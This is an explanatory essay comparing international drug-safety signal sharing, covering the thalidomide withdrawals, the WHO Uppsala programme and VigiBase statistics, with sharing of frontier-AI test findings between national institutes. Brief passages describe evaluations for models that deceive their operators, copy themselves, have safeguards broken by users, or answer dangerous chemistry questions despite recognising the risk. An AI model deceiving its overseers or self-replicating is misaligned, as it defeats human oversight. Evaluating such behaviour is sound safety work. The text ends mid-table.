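# Sharing Drug-Safety Signals Between National Regulators as a Model for AI Test Findings

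## Who oversees medicines and who tests frontier AI

Governments now test AI models built by companies in other countries. Suppose Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, finds that a new American model can guide an untrained person through a serious cyberattack. Whom does the institute tell, on what terms, and who must then act?

Medicines regulators have dealt with much the same questions about drugs since the 1960s. A drug from one country may be on sale in dozens of others, and the first evidence that it harms people can appear in any of them. Regulators share that evidence while it is still uncertain, through a pooled database in Uppsala, Sweden, under written promises of confidentiality, and in regular closed meetings. Each regulator then decides what to do in its own territory, and two regulators sometimes reach different decisions about the same drug. Specialists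 call the work of detecting, assessing and preventing harm from medicines pharmacovigilance, and most of it happens after a drug has gone on sale. How much of this system could work for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, depends first on who the parties are and what powers each has.

### What a medicines regulator can do

A medicines regulator is a public authority that decides which medicines companies may sell in its territory. A company with a new drug must test it, usually in animals and then in successively larger trials on people, and submit the results, manufacturing details and proposed label text to the regulator. The regulator's scientists assess whether the benefits outweigh the harms for a particular use in particular patients, and the company may not sell the drug until they are satisfied.

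Authorisation brings duties that last as long as the drug is on the market. The company must keep collecting adverse reaction reports, each describing one patient whom someone suspects the medicine harmed, and pass them to the regulator. American law gives it 15 calendar days to report a reaction that is serious and not on the label. Doctors and patients can report reactions too. When the evidence amounts to a safety signal (roughly, a suspicion strong enough to investigate), the regulator assesses it and can require a new warning, restrict the drug to certain patients, suspend it, or withdraw its authorisation. Companies often pull a drug themselves, knowing that the regulator could otherwise force them to.

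### Why danger shows up late

This monitoring is necessary because trials can't catch everything. The basic reason, according to WHO's *What is Pharmacovigilance?*, is that a trial follows a relatively small number of selected people for a short time. A calculation called the rule of three shows how much a small trial can miss.

Suppose a drug causes a grave reaction in a fraction p of the people who take it, and that patients react independently. The chance that none of n patients has the reaction is (1 − p)^n, which for small p is very close to e^(−np). That chance is 5 per cent when np is almost exactly 3. So if a trial of n patients produces no case, the highest true rate consistent with that result, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, is about 3/n. For a trial of 3,000 patients, that is 1 in 1,000. If a million people then take the drug, about a thousand of them could have the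 reaction.

The same calculation can guide planning. The BMJ's *Rare adverse events in clinical trials* (2017) says researchers must study 3,000 patients to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case of a reaction that affects 1 in 1,000. For a reaction ten times rarer, they would need 30,000, and about three in four trials of 3,000 patients would record no cases. INHN's *Potential sampling error in an RCT* considers 1,000 patients without an event, where the limit is about 1 in 333, and concludes that the true rate has a 95 per cent probability of lying below it. This slightly overstates the result. If the true rate were above the limit, more than 95 per cent of such trials would produce at least one case, but that does not tell us how probable any given rate is. *Statistical Inference for the Occurrence Probability of Rare Events* (Iwasaki and Yoshida, 2005) gives an interpretation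 that is easier to remember, which is that after no cases among n patients, three cases among the next n would be quite possible.

The rule deals only with the number of patients. A trial that excludes people with kidney disease, however large, will not reveal a reaction that only they suffer, and a two-year trial will miss a cancer that takes ten years to grow. The rule also does not help with harms that are common without the drug. If a drug causes a few extra heart attacks in elderly patients, some patients on the placebo will have heart attacks too, and the researchers have to detect a small difference between the two groups. Most trials are not sized to detect such a difference because, as the BMJ also points out, their designers choose the number of patients needed to show a benefit.

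### The medicines authorities

A single US agency, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), holds most of the powers described above. It approves new drugs, can order a company to change a label or run a further study, and can withdraw an approval after offering the company a hearing.

In the European Union, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses most new types of medicine, but the European Commission authorises them. The EMA's Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC) examines suspected harms and recommends action. Its recommendations bind companies only once the Commission, or the national authority that authorised the medicine, turns them into a decision. National authorities, such as France's ANSM and Germany's BfArM, still license many older and generic drugs, and in an emergency they can suspend a drug in their own countries while the European review is still running.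 Britain, now outside the Union, has its own regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency.

In Japan, the Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Agency (PMDA) reviews applications and safety reports, while the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare grants approvals and issues orders. Foreign regulators working with Japan therefore deal with both, and FDA's *International Agreements & Information Sharing* lists both as partners.

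The World Health Organization (WHO) runs the Programme for International Drug Monitoring, through which national centres pool the adverse reaction reports they collect in their own countries. By the WHO's count, more than 145 specialists from 67 countries attended the programme's annual meeting in Costa Rica in September 2026. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre, an independent Swedish foundation, keeps the programme's database and searches it for signals. The WHO does not regulate drugs, and neither it nor the centre can withdraw a drug from sale in any country, so they can only inform the authorities that can.

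### The AI testing institutes

On the AI side the bodies are much younger, and most of them can't order anything.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests leading models before and after release. It reports a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Ministers limited its role from the start. The department's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) says the institute "is not a regulator", takes no responsibility for release decisions, and does not aim to designate any system as safe through its evaluations. It was to share results with other countries where companies would deploy the models, if it could do so securely. A different government wrote that paper, but the position on the institute's powers has not changed. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026),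 published in October, says AISI "is not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers".

AISI cannot require companies to give it access to their models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that it relies on the companies' goodwill and that changing this would take legislation. The paper cites a Politico report that in September 2026 the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days.

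The American institute began as the AI Safety Institute and then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026, when FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) appeared, it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department, and works through voluntary agreements with developers. Its latest agreements, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, date from May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

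NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's tasks, which cover cyber, biological and chemical risks and include no power to give a company orders. One task is to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", which could make discussions with a foreign tester awkward.

The US government can still stop a model through export-control law, although the Commerce Department's testing centre has no such power of its own. In early June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that calls for a voluntary framework. Developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before releasing them to other trusted partners, and the director of the National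 Security Agency determines which models qualify. That part of the order does not authorise compulsory licensing. Ten days after the signing, the administration issued an export-control directive that barred non-US nationals from two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic suspended both for all users a day later, and the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions in under three weeks, as Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that Congress might consider this episode alongside the voluntary order. The two seem somewhat inconsistent.

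The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the exception among the bodies that test. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to request information and access to a model, require a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, including for refusing access. It can also call on a company to restrict or recall a model, and can require a withdrawal when it identifies non-compliance or a serious systemic risk. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* sets out these powers, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains when they apply. They come close to the powers a medicines regulator has after a drug is on sale. The resemblance is weaker before release, because a developer must notify the Commission of a very advanced model and manage its risks but need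 not wait for permission. The Commission also says it prefers to start with technical talks with companies, and keeps its formal powers for cases where talks are not enough.

Japan opened an AI Safety Institute in 2024, inside a government agency for information technology. It publishes guidance on evaluating models and has no enforcement powers. *AI Safety Institutes*, a commentary on the OECD's AI policy site, groups it with the British, American, Canadian and Singaporean institutes as bodies that evaluate AI systems, do research and exchange information. The commentary notes that the EU office can also regulate.

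### What a test finding is

A test finding is a result from testing an AI model that points to a dangerous capability, dangerous behaviour or a failed safeguard. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said AISI's evaluators would check whether a model makes it easier for someone to commit cybercrime or acquire weapons, whether a determined user can break its safeguards, and whether it tends to deceive its operators or can copy itself without their help. They would also look for harms to society, such as manipulation and discrimination. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), published after two years of testing, covers much the same subjects.

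DualChem, a chemistry test that the company Scale AI developed with CAISSI, shows what such results can look like. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on its 600 questions, which cover chemistry that could be used for good or harm. The best models answered roughly 67 per cent correctly, which is evidence about capability. The test also produced evidence about safeguards, because models usually answered questions even when they recognised them as potentially dangerous. Scale's research lead told FedScoop that the team wanted to know how much "uplift" a novice could get, meaning help beyond what the person already knew.

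A test finding records what a model did under test conditions, whether or not anyone has been harmed. It therefore depends heavily on elicitation, the prompts, tools and effort that testers use to bring out what a model can do. NIST reports that developers frequently give CAISI versions whose safeguards they have reduced or removed. A dangerous answer from such a version shows what the model can do, but not whether a member of the public could get the same answer from the product on sale. Testers can just as easily underestimate a model by trying too little, a problem that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology put on AISI's research agenda in 2023.

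The argument that governments should share AI test findings much as medicines regulators share safety evidence is an argument by analogy. Medicines regulators protect their own populations better because they give one another early, unproven and often confidential evidence about products that cross borders, while each keeps the right to decide for itself. Frontier models also cross borders, and the first evidence of danger may come from testers outside the maker's country.

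## Thalidomide and the start of international drug monitoring

International monitoring of drug harms began because of thalidomide, a sedative that the West German company Chemie Grünenthal put on sale in 1957. Other companies sold it under licence as Distaval in Britain, Neurosedyn in Sweden, Kevadon in Canada and Isomin in Japan. Most people took it to sleep, and some pregnant women took it for nausea. A single dose in early pregnancy could stop a baby's arms and legs from forming properly, or damage the ears, heart and other organs.

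Nobody knows exactly how many babies thalidomide harmed. The Government of Canada's *Evaluation of the Thalidomide Survivors Contribution Program 2015 to 2019* puts the number at over ten thousand worldwide, besides an unknown number of miscarriages and stillbirths. The government's *Fact Sheet* on the drug gives about 12,000 babies in 46 countries, some 8,000 of whom lived past their first birthday, and The Conversation's *We need answers to the thalidomide tragedy to ensure drug safety today* gives an estimate of 24,000. The figures probably differ partly because many affected babies died before anyone had connected their condition with a drug.

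### How the warning travelled

In 1960 two German doctors, Kosenow and Pfeiffer, described a new type of malformation, and during 1961 doctors in many places saw more cases. Lenz and Knapp (1962), in *Die Thalidomid-Embryopathie*, found that it affected 0.17 per cent of newborns in Hamburg, or about 1 in 600, while other malformations had not become more common. A harm this distinctive is much easier to notice than a few extra heart attacks among elderly patients, but doctors still had to find the cause. Widukind Lenz, a Hamburg paediatrician, linked it to the sleeping pill thalidomide in November 1961 after asking mothers what they had taken. William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney, suspected the same link from his own patients.

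Companies may have had hints much earlier. The Conversation, drawing on a book by three European campaigners, reports that the American firm Smith, Kline and French tested thalidomide in 1958 and declined to license it, partly because two women in its tests had deformed babies. A doctor at Grünenthal heard of further cases in 1959. Neither piece of information appears to have reached a regulator.

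Lenz warned Grünenthal and then raised his suspicion at a medical meeting. The Sunday newspaper *Welt am Sonntag* reported it on 26 November, and Grünenthal withdrew the drug almost at once. The news then spread fastest between companies. The William S. Merrell Company, which sold thalidomide in Canada and wanted to sell it in the United States, says it learned of the birth defects on 29 November. Dainippon, the main Japanese seller, received notice on 4 December, according to *サリドマイド事件の歴史的資料* (Kawamata, 2022), a history by a journalist who spent decades collecting documents on the case.

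The medical journals were slower. *The Lancet* printed McBride's letter in mid-December, when the drug had already left the German and British markets, and Lenz's in January. No international arrangement required governments to tell each other, and some people heard by chance. The American heart specialist Helen Taussig learned of the European cases from a student in January 1962 and went to Europe to investigate, as *Helen B. Taussig (1898-1986)* recounts.

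### When each country stopped sales

| Country | When the warning arrived | When sales officially stopped |
|---|---|---|
| West Germany | Mid-November 1961, from Lenz | Late November 1961 |
| Britain | Late November 1961 | 2 December 1961 |
| Sweden | By December 1961 | December 1961 |
| Canada | Company 29 November, officials 1 December 1961 | 2 March 1962 |
| Italy | By January 1962 at the latest, through *The Lancet* | Well into 1962 |
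| Japan | Company 4 December, ministry 6 December 1961 | 13 September 1962 |
| United States | Company 29 November 1961 | Never approved for sale |

Accounts differ slightly on the first two dates. *The Canadian Tragedy*, by the Thalidomide Victims Association of Canada, gives 2 December for both West Germany and Britain, and the Canadian government's evaluation also puts the German withdrawal in December. The association's other history, *What is thalidomide?*, dates the withdrawals to the end of November and early December, which fits the newspaper report and the notices to licensees. The Canadian withdrawal is usually dated to spring 1962, which is a little late for the official withdrawal, although The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Thalidomide in Canada* notes that some pharmacies still had the drug in mid-May.

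Thalidomide sometimes remained available after its official withdrawal. New Zealand was among the earliest countries to act, recalling the drug on 4 December 1961, but people could still obtain it there until at least August 1962, according to Klausen. Kawamata found that some pharmacies in Japan were still selling it around August 1963, and that one hospital pharmacy had a container of it after 1972.

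### Canada and the United States

Merrell applied to sell thalidomide in both Canada and the United States, and the victims' association says Canada approved it on the same information that American officials found insufficient. Merrell submitted its 500-page Canadian application on 8 September 1960 and had approval by 22 November, less than eleven weeks later. Pharmacies began selling the drug in April 1961.

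In Washington the application went to Frances Kelsey, a Canadian-born reviewer at the FDA, who kept asking for more data. One reason was a report of nerve damage, a harm unrelated to the birth defects. Leslie Florence, a British doctor, had written to the *British Medical Journal* about patients who developed tingling and coldness in their feet and hands after months on the drug and improved when they stopped. Kelsey knew of this and asked Merrell to show that thalidomide was safe in pregnancy, which the company never did. Merrell gave up its application after the birth defects became known, as Global Health NOW recounts. Kelsey could hold out because American law required the company to get approval before selling the drug. Even so, Merrell had given pills to American doctors for supposed trials, as Scientific American's *Medical Sleuthing Identified the Dangers of Thalidomide* describes.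 The victims' association counts 17 recognised American victims.

Canadian officials heard about the birth defects on 1 December 1961, according to a newspaper report from the following summer that The Conversation cites. Ninety-one days later, they asked the two manufacturers to withdraw the drug. J. Waldo Monteith, the health minister, denied that the government had delayed, and said the early reports were "sketchy". The first notice may well have been sketchy, but Grünenthal had by then withdrawn its own product, and officials could have written to Lenz or McBride for details.

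Canada's Food and Drug Directorate also had weak powers. *Regulating prescription drugs for patient safety* (Herder et al., 2014) points out that most of the thalidomide in Canada went to doctors as free samples, which the directorate had no legal authority to control. This helps explain why the drug stayed in circulation after March, but not the three-month delay before then, because the withdrawal was voluntary and made at the directorate's request, which could have come in December. The directorate's head, C.A. Morrell, seemed unconvinced of the need for the withdrawal even afterwards. When a doctor protested, Morrell replied that there was every possibility of bringing thalidomide back if the profession took a stand, and encouraged him to rally his colleagues.

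In December 1962 Canada's Parliament passed an Act that restricted the distribution of drug samples and banned the sale of thalidomide. Herder et al. call Canada the last developed country to remove the drug, but this is true only if the removal is dated from the Act, because Japanese sales continued for six months after the Canadian manufacturers withdrew it. The Act did not let the directorate order a recall, a power that Canada's regulator gained only in 2014.

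### Japan

Japan's health ministry cleared thalidomide in a review of less than two hours. An internal rule let it rely on foreign judgement and license well-known medicines already on sale in Europe or America after little more than paperwork. But no country was selling thalidomide at that point, according to *サリドマイド薬害について* (2010) by Ishizue (いしずえ), the Japanese victims' foundation, so there was no foreign judgement to rely on. Grünenthal was still preparing its own launch.

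On 6 December 1961, two days after receiving the warning, Dainippon discussed it with the ministry. They concluded that the warning had no scientific basis, and sales continued. The Bonn bureau chief of the *Asahi Shimbun*, a national newspaper, told Kawamata decades later that in the same month he had sent his head office a story about thalidomide, which the paper did not print.

Most Japanese doctors and patients therefore had little chance of hearing about the danger until the press reported it on 17 May 1962. The manufacturers then stopped shipping the drug, but shops kept selling their remaining stock. On 28 August a researcher presented Japanese cases at a scientific meeting, and newspapers covered them. The manufacturers stopped sales on 13 September, 281 days after Dainippon's talk with the ministry. Japanese accounts usually put the delay at ten months, counting from the German withdrawal.

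The ministry did not need proof to suspend a sleeping pill in December 1961. The evidence was open to doubt, since Lenz relied on mothers' recollections, which can mislead, and researchers had not yet reproduced the malformations in animals. But the harm, if real, was permanent, and a few months' suspension would have inconvenienced patients very little. Kawamata cites a 1962 newspaper count of about 40 sleeping drugs on sale in Japan. Of the 15 best known, only six contained thalidomide, so patients could have switched to another product while the ministry looked into the German cases.

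In the 1974 settlement, the Japanese government and Dainippon accepted that thalidomide had caused the injuries and accepted responsibility for them. The ministry acknowledges this in the *2017 Guide for the Management of Thalidomide Embryopathy* (Ohnishi and Hinoshita, 2017), a medical guide it funded.

### How many births the delays caused

Kawamata writes that the late halt and the poor recall doubled the number of Japanese victims. Japan had an estimated 1,000 victims, of whom roughly two-thirds were stillborn or died soon after birth, and 309 people received compensation. If the doubling is right, the delay accounts for around 500 of the victims, including perhaps 150 of the 309 survivors. Kawamata doesn't show a calculation, but the victims' birth dates may help test the claim.

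Thalidomide affects a baby's limbs when the mother takes it between about day 35 and day 49 of pregnancy. A full-term pregnancy is counted as 280 days, so an affected baby carried to term is born 231 to 245 days after the dose. A woman who took the drug at that stage on 6 December 1961, the day Dainippon talked with the ministry, would have given birth between late July and early August 1962. Affected children born at full term after that were injured by pills taken when the ministry already knew of the warning.

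Japan's National Institute of Public Health (国立保健医療科学院) reports 253 cases that the courts and a government committee had confirmed by the mid-1970s, with births from 1959 to 1964 and a peak in 1962. Testing the doubling would require monthly birth counts, because 1962 includes births from before and after the August cutoff. But the 1964 births do show that exposure continued after the recall, since a child born at full term that year must have been exposed in May 1963 or later, more than seven months after sales had officially stopped.

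There seems to be no comparable estimate for Canada. The victims' association asks how many babies a faster withdrawal would have spared but gives no figure. By the same arithmetic, the affected births that a prompt response might have prevented fell between late July and early November 1962, plus some later ones from leftover stock. More than 100 affected Canadians survived. Campaigners whose book is discussed in The Conversation think over 400 babies may have been affected, many of whom died early.

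### A missing warning and a delayed response

These histories contain two different failures. Until late November 1961, regulators nearly everywhere lacked the warning. After that, officials in Canada and Japan had the warning within days but did not act on it for months. A system for sharing evidence directly addresses only the first failure.

An international collection of adverse reaction reports could have helped only once someone suspected thalidomide, because each report names a suspected medicine. Before Lenz and McBride, doctors who saw these babies generally did not suspect a sedative, so they would have had nothing to send. But the collection could have brought scattered suspicions together sooner. Lenz and McBride worked on opposite sides of the world, and a few similar reports from other countries might have led a regulator to investigate either man's hunch. Doctors would also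 have had somewhere to report other than the manufacturer, which had the most information and the strongest commercial reason to doubt their reports.

Sharing could also have reduced the delay in responding somewhat. Monteith complained that the reports were sketchy, and the Japanese objection was that they were unscientific. Case histories with the dates on which each mother took the drug would have been harder to dismiss than a notice from a licensor. Some governments needed less evidence to act. *A history of thalidomide in India* recounts that in August 1962 India's deputy health minister told parliament that the government had cancelled an importer's licence because of the toxic effects other countries had recorded.

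But more evidence from abroad would not have given Canada's directorate authority over free samples, or made the Japanese ministry suspend a drug on reasonable suspicion. Both required national laws and officials willing to use them. Most AI testing institutes have even less authority than the directorate had.

A private exchange between two governments does not put either under public pressure to act. In Japan, both steps towards withdrawal followed newspaper reports. If the *Asahi Shimbun* had printed its correspondent's story in December, the ministry would have had to defend its decision in public five months earlier. A country's delay can also harm people elsewhere. NPOJIP, a Japanese pharmacovigilance group, counts 38 affected children in Taiwan, which imported the drug from Japan.

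### What governments built

Governments first reformed their own drug regulation. In 1962 the US Congress strengthened the FDA with the Kefauver-Harris amendments, and in 1963 Britain set up a Committee on the Safety of Drugs, which *The History of Thalidomide* attributes to the disaster. The FDA introduced voluntary reporting of adverse reactions in 1963, after several years of preparation. Canada's health ministry asked the Royal College of Physicians and Surgeons to review the ministry's drug approval process, and the college also suggested monitoring medicines already on the market, according to *Faint Warning*, a Canadian investigation of the reporting system. Japan took longer, writing most of the promises from the thalidomide settlement into law only in 1979, according to Kawamata.

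Countries worked together through the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of the WHO's member states. The sixteenth Assembly met in Geneva from 7 to 23 May 1963 (People's Health Movement, *WHA16*). Denmark, Finland, Iceland, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden proposed a draft resolution titled *Clinical and pharmacological evaluation of drugs* (World Health Assembly, 1963), and the Assembly adopted resolution WHA16.36 under the same title.

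WHA16.36 reaffirmed the need to spread information on adverse reactions quickly. According to a summary by the St Vincent and the Grenadines Ministry of Health, it invited states to collect information systematically on serious reactions during a medicine's development and, in particular, after its release. It also asked them to tell the WHO promptly when they banned or restricted a drug because of such reactions. Collected reports can alert regulators before any of them has decided to restrict a drug, whereas news of a ban comes only after a decision, and in 1961 regulators could mostly learn of such decisions from the companies anyway. Neither request obliged a government that received the information to act on it.

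After a further resolution in 1967, the WHO opened a pilot project in 1968, first in Alexandria, Virginia, and later at its headquarters in Geneva. The project aimed to develop a system that any country could use to detect unknown or poorly understood adverse effects, according to WHO's *The Importance of Pharmacovigilance* (2002). Ten countries took part, all of which already ran national reporting systems, according to *WHODrug* (Lagerlund, Strese and colleagues, 2020). Canada was among them, but Japan was not. From September 1968, however, a national laboratory in Tokyo collected FDA material and sent it to Japan's health ministry every month, according to the ministry (厚生労働省, 2009).

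The pilot had to group reports on the same drug even when it was sold under different names. A Swedish report about Neurosedyn and a Canadian one about Kevadon both concern thalidomide, but a clerk sorting by brand name would file them separately. The programme therefore gave each ingredient a numerical code and linked every national brand to it, so that reports on one drug could be counted together whatever name the doctor used. Lagerlund and colleagues trace today's international drug dictionary to that code.

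Participants at a 1971 WHO meeting recommended that countries set up national centres to collect reports and offered guidelines for running them. They expected that pooling the reports would shorten the time needed to recognise a reaction and make its importance easier to judge. In 1978 the operation moved, with Swedish government support, to a new foundation in Uppsala, now the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, while the WHO kept responsibility for policy. The programme's membership grew from the original ten countries to 67 by 2002 and to 178, including associate members, by November 2023.

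## What a safety signal is and how the Uppsala centre finds one

Ten countries began pooling reports in 1968, and the collection has grown into a database called VigiBase. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre searches it for safety signals, a term that has a narrower meaning for regulators than in everyday speech.

### What counts as a signal

The Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *What is a signal?* defines a signal as information on a new or known side effect that a medicine may be causing. A signal typically requires more than one report. The centre calls it "essentially only a hypothesis", though one with enough data and argument to justify further assessment.

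In an invented example, a man of 70 faints three weeks after starting a new drug, and his doctor suspects the drug and sends the national centre an adverse reaction report. The doctor may be wrong, because people of 70 faint for many reasons. Later, assessors read 25 such reports and see that several patients fainted within a month of starting the drug and stopped fainting when they gave it up. The assessors now have a safety signal. A regulator then compares hospital records and finds that users of the drug faint more often than similar patients who don't take it. The regulator accepts that the drug can cause fainting, which is now a confirmed risk, and takes regulatory action by adding a warning to the drug's label.

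Things don't always happen in that order. A regulator may suspend a drug based on a signal alone, as Japan's ministry could have done with thalidomide in December 1961. It may also confirm a risk and take no action if the label already covers it.

Researchers often use "signal" more loosely, for any drug and reaction that appear together in reports more often than a formula predicts. *Real-world pharmacovigilance analysis and cross-database consistency assessment of resmetirom-related adverse events* (Zhong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports 62 "robust" signals for resmetirom, a drug for a liver disease linked to obesity. They included diarrhoea and nausea, and only 16 were in neither the American nor the European product information. Such a result is better called a statistical alert, because nobody has yet assessed the cases behind it.

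### Borderline cases

A harm already on the label can still produce a signal if new reports add information about it. The Uppsala centre's examples include a worse outcome than doctors expected, a group of patients at special risk, a riskier range of doses, and an effect that a whole class of drugs may share. A known harm that proves more frequent than the label states would also qualify, because doctors need to know how common a drug's harms are when deciding whether to prescribe it.

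However, reports are poor evidence of how often a side effect occurs, because more reports may only mean that more people are taking the drug. Trials had already shown that lecanemab, a treatment for early Alzheimer's disease, can cause swelling and small bleeds in the brain. In *Neurological and systemic adverse event reporting patterns for lecanemab*, Alorfi and Algarni (2026) counted 131 reports of all kinds on the drug in VigiBase for 2023, 979 for 2024 and 1,102 for 2025. Lecanemab was new to the market in 2023, so growing use probably explains most of the rise.

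Publicity can also produce a cluster of reports. After a television programme about a drug, patients and doctors report reactions they would otherwise have left unreported, which *Reporting patterns of adverse drug withdrawal events using individual case safety reports* calls stimulated reporting. These reports may all be accurate. An assessor should look at when the reactions began rather than when the reports arrived. If the reactions are spread over the previous five years, the programme explains why people reported them all in one month, but not the reactions themselves. The cluster becomes a signal if the cases are convincing when read, but it adds little if they only repeat what viewers heard on television.

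The centre's description includes the word "typically", so a single report may be enough for a signal. One report of a patient who reacts to a drug, recovers after stopping it, and reacts again when the doctor restarts it is more persuasive than a dozen reports that give only a drug name and a symptom.

The definition also covers benefits and a lack of effect. For example, if several women become pregnant while taking a contraceptive with another medicine, their reports could amount to a signal that the other medicine may be weakening the contraceptive.

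A signal does not have to come from a database. Lenz came to suspect thalidomide in November 1961 by questioning mothers, and his suspicion would have met the definition.

### How one report reaches Uppsala

The patient who fainted and the doctor can each report to the national centre, which in many countries is part of the medicines regulator, or to the company that makes the drug. *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems* (Panajotovikj and Mestres, 2026) examines who sends the reports in several databases, excluding reports on Covid-19 vaccines. Consumers send 41 per cent of the VigiBase reports whose sender is known, and physicians send 40 per cent. In Japan's national database, physicians send 71 per cent and consumers 7 per cent.

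The European Union, like the United States, gives companies 15 days to report a serious reaction that happened anywhere in the world, but it includes reactions already on the label. Companies have 90 days to report a non-serious reaction that happened inside the Union. *Global Reporting Patterns of Suspected Adverse Drug Reactions* (Dhakal, 2025) gives the usual criteria for "serious": the patient dies or nearly dies, needs hospital care or a longer stay, suffers lasting disability, or has a baby with a birth defect. Other reactions also count as serious if a health professional judges them medically important. The man who fainted counts as a serious case if he went into hospital, but possibly not if he sat down and recovered. Swissmedic (2026), the Swiss regulator, reported in May that a recent revision of the international guideline behind these rules had entered its implementation phase.

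National centres send their reports to Uppsala in a common electronic format called E2B, which has a separate field for each item, such as the patient's age, the dose and the date the reaction began. The format comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree technical standards. Lindquist (2008) explains in *VigiBase, the WHO Global ICSR Database System* that the centre required only four items: the reporting country, a case number, at least one drug and at least one reaction. It accepted reports with everything else missing, reasoning that a busy doctor's concern may be valid even when the form is half empty. For countries without suitable software, the centre and Swissmedic built a web-based reporting tool called VigiFlow.

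The reaction also needs a standard name, because one doctor may write "fainting", another "passed out" and a third "syncope", the medical term. Coders match each description to an entry in MedDRA, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities. *Analysis of interstitial lung disease in pharmacovigilance databases* describes MedDRA as having five levels. The lowest contains phrases close to what doctors and patients write. Each phrase belongs to a "preferred term", as "fainting" does to "syncope", and most counting uses these preferred terms. The three levels above group them into increasingly broad categories, ending with parts of the body such as the nervous system.

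The coding determines which reports researchers count together. In the lecanemab data, 360 reported reactions are coded under a preferred term for brain swelling seen on scans of patients taking this type of drug, and another 32 are coded under the general term "brain edema". Some of the 32 may well describe the same condition. Researchers will miss those if they count only the first term, but will mix them with headaches if they count all nervous system reactions.

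Drug names go through a similar process, using the dictionary that grew out of the 1968 pilot's ingredient codes. By March 2007 it listed about 1,095,000 products, made from some 9,800 ingredients.

Finally, the national centre sends its reports to Uppsala. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Being a member of the WHO Programme for International Drug Monitoring* asks for this at least once a quarter and preferably more often. The EMA's *Transfer of data on suspected adverse reactions to WHO* explains that EU law requires the agency to promptly send the centre reports of suspected reactions that occurred in the Union, which it has done regularly since 2017. The two organisations updated the terms in 2020 to fit European privacy law and have kept them through two later reviews.

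A company may take 15 days to tell the regulator, and a regulator that reports quarterly may hold the case for another three months. When Lindquist described the system, the centre ran its standard search of the whole database four times a year. So a report that just missed each deadline could have waited more than six months before anyone compared it with similar reports from other countries.

### How the centre searches the database

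The centre can calculate whether fainting makes up an unusually large share of the VigiBase reports on a drug, but not how often the drug makes people faint, because VigiBase has no records of people who took it and stayed well.

Take a database of 1,000,000 reports, of which 2,000 name the drug, 5,000 name fainting and 25 name both. Fainting appears in 0.5 per cent of all reports. If it had no connection with the drug, about 0.5 per cent of the drug's 2,000 reports should mention it as well, which gives the expected count, E:

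E = (2,000 × 5,000) / 1,000,000 = 10

The observed count, O, is 25. The centre compares the two with a measure called the information component, or IC:

IC = log2((O + 0.5) / (E + 0.5)) = log2(25.5 / 10.5) ≈ 1.28

An IC of 0 means the database has as many reports of the pair as expected, an IC of 1 means roughly twice as many, and an IC of 2 means roughly four times as many. An IC of 1.28 corresponds to a ratio of about 2.4.

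Adding 0.5 to both the observed and expected counts dampens ratios based on very few reports. Suppose a drug has one report of a rare reaction and the expected count is 0.01. The plain ratio is 100, which looks alarming even though it is based on one patient. With the halves added, the ratio falls to 1.5 / 0.51, or about 2.9. When the counts are larger, such as 25 and 10, the halves make little difference.

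The centre also needs to know how far chance could have inflated the result. The usual method treats the true ratio of observed to expected reports as unknown and starts from a gamma distribution with an average of 1, which represents no association. If reports arrive independently at random, the ratio has, after the count, a gamma distribution with parameters O + 0.5 and E + 0.5. Its average is (O + 0.5) / (E + 0.5), the same ratio that appears in the formula for the IC. The lower bound, written IC025, is the logarithm of the value that the ratio has only a 2.5 per cent chance of falling below. In the example that value is 1.58, so IC025 is about 0.66. (A common shortcut, IC − 3.3/√(O + 0.5) − 2/(O + 0.5)^1.5, gives 0.61.)

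Zhong and colleagues use a common rule that flags a pair if it has at least three reports and its lower bound is above 0. The fainting reports pass easily, since 18 would have been enough with 10 expected. Other researchers use different formulas and cut-offs. Panajotovikj and Mestres, for instance, compare the reaction's share of the drug's reports with its share of the reports on other drugs, and require at least five reports.

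### Why a high IC is not proof

The lower bound allows for chance in a single comparison, but searching the database involves a vast number of them. Panajotovikj and Mestres found 8,485 drugs and 24,537 reaction terms across VigiBase and three national databases, which makes about 208 million possible pairs. Most never occur in any report, but some of the many that do will pass the test by chance.

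A harder problem is that people take medicines because they are ill, so effects of the illness can be mistaken for reactions to the drug. Liver cirrhosis was among the prominent alerts that Zhong and colleagues found for resmetirom, but the disease it treats can also progress to cirrhosis. The lecanemab data include 61 reports of Alzheimer-type dementia as a suspected reaction, although doctors give the drug only to people with Alzheimer's disease. A large database does not remove this kind of error, because every additional patient has the disease too.

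The IC also depends on how people report and on what else the database contains. The following variations on the fainting example show how much it can change even though the drug is equally dangerous in each.

| What happens | Observed | Expected | IC | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
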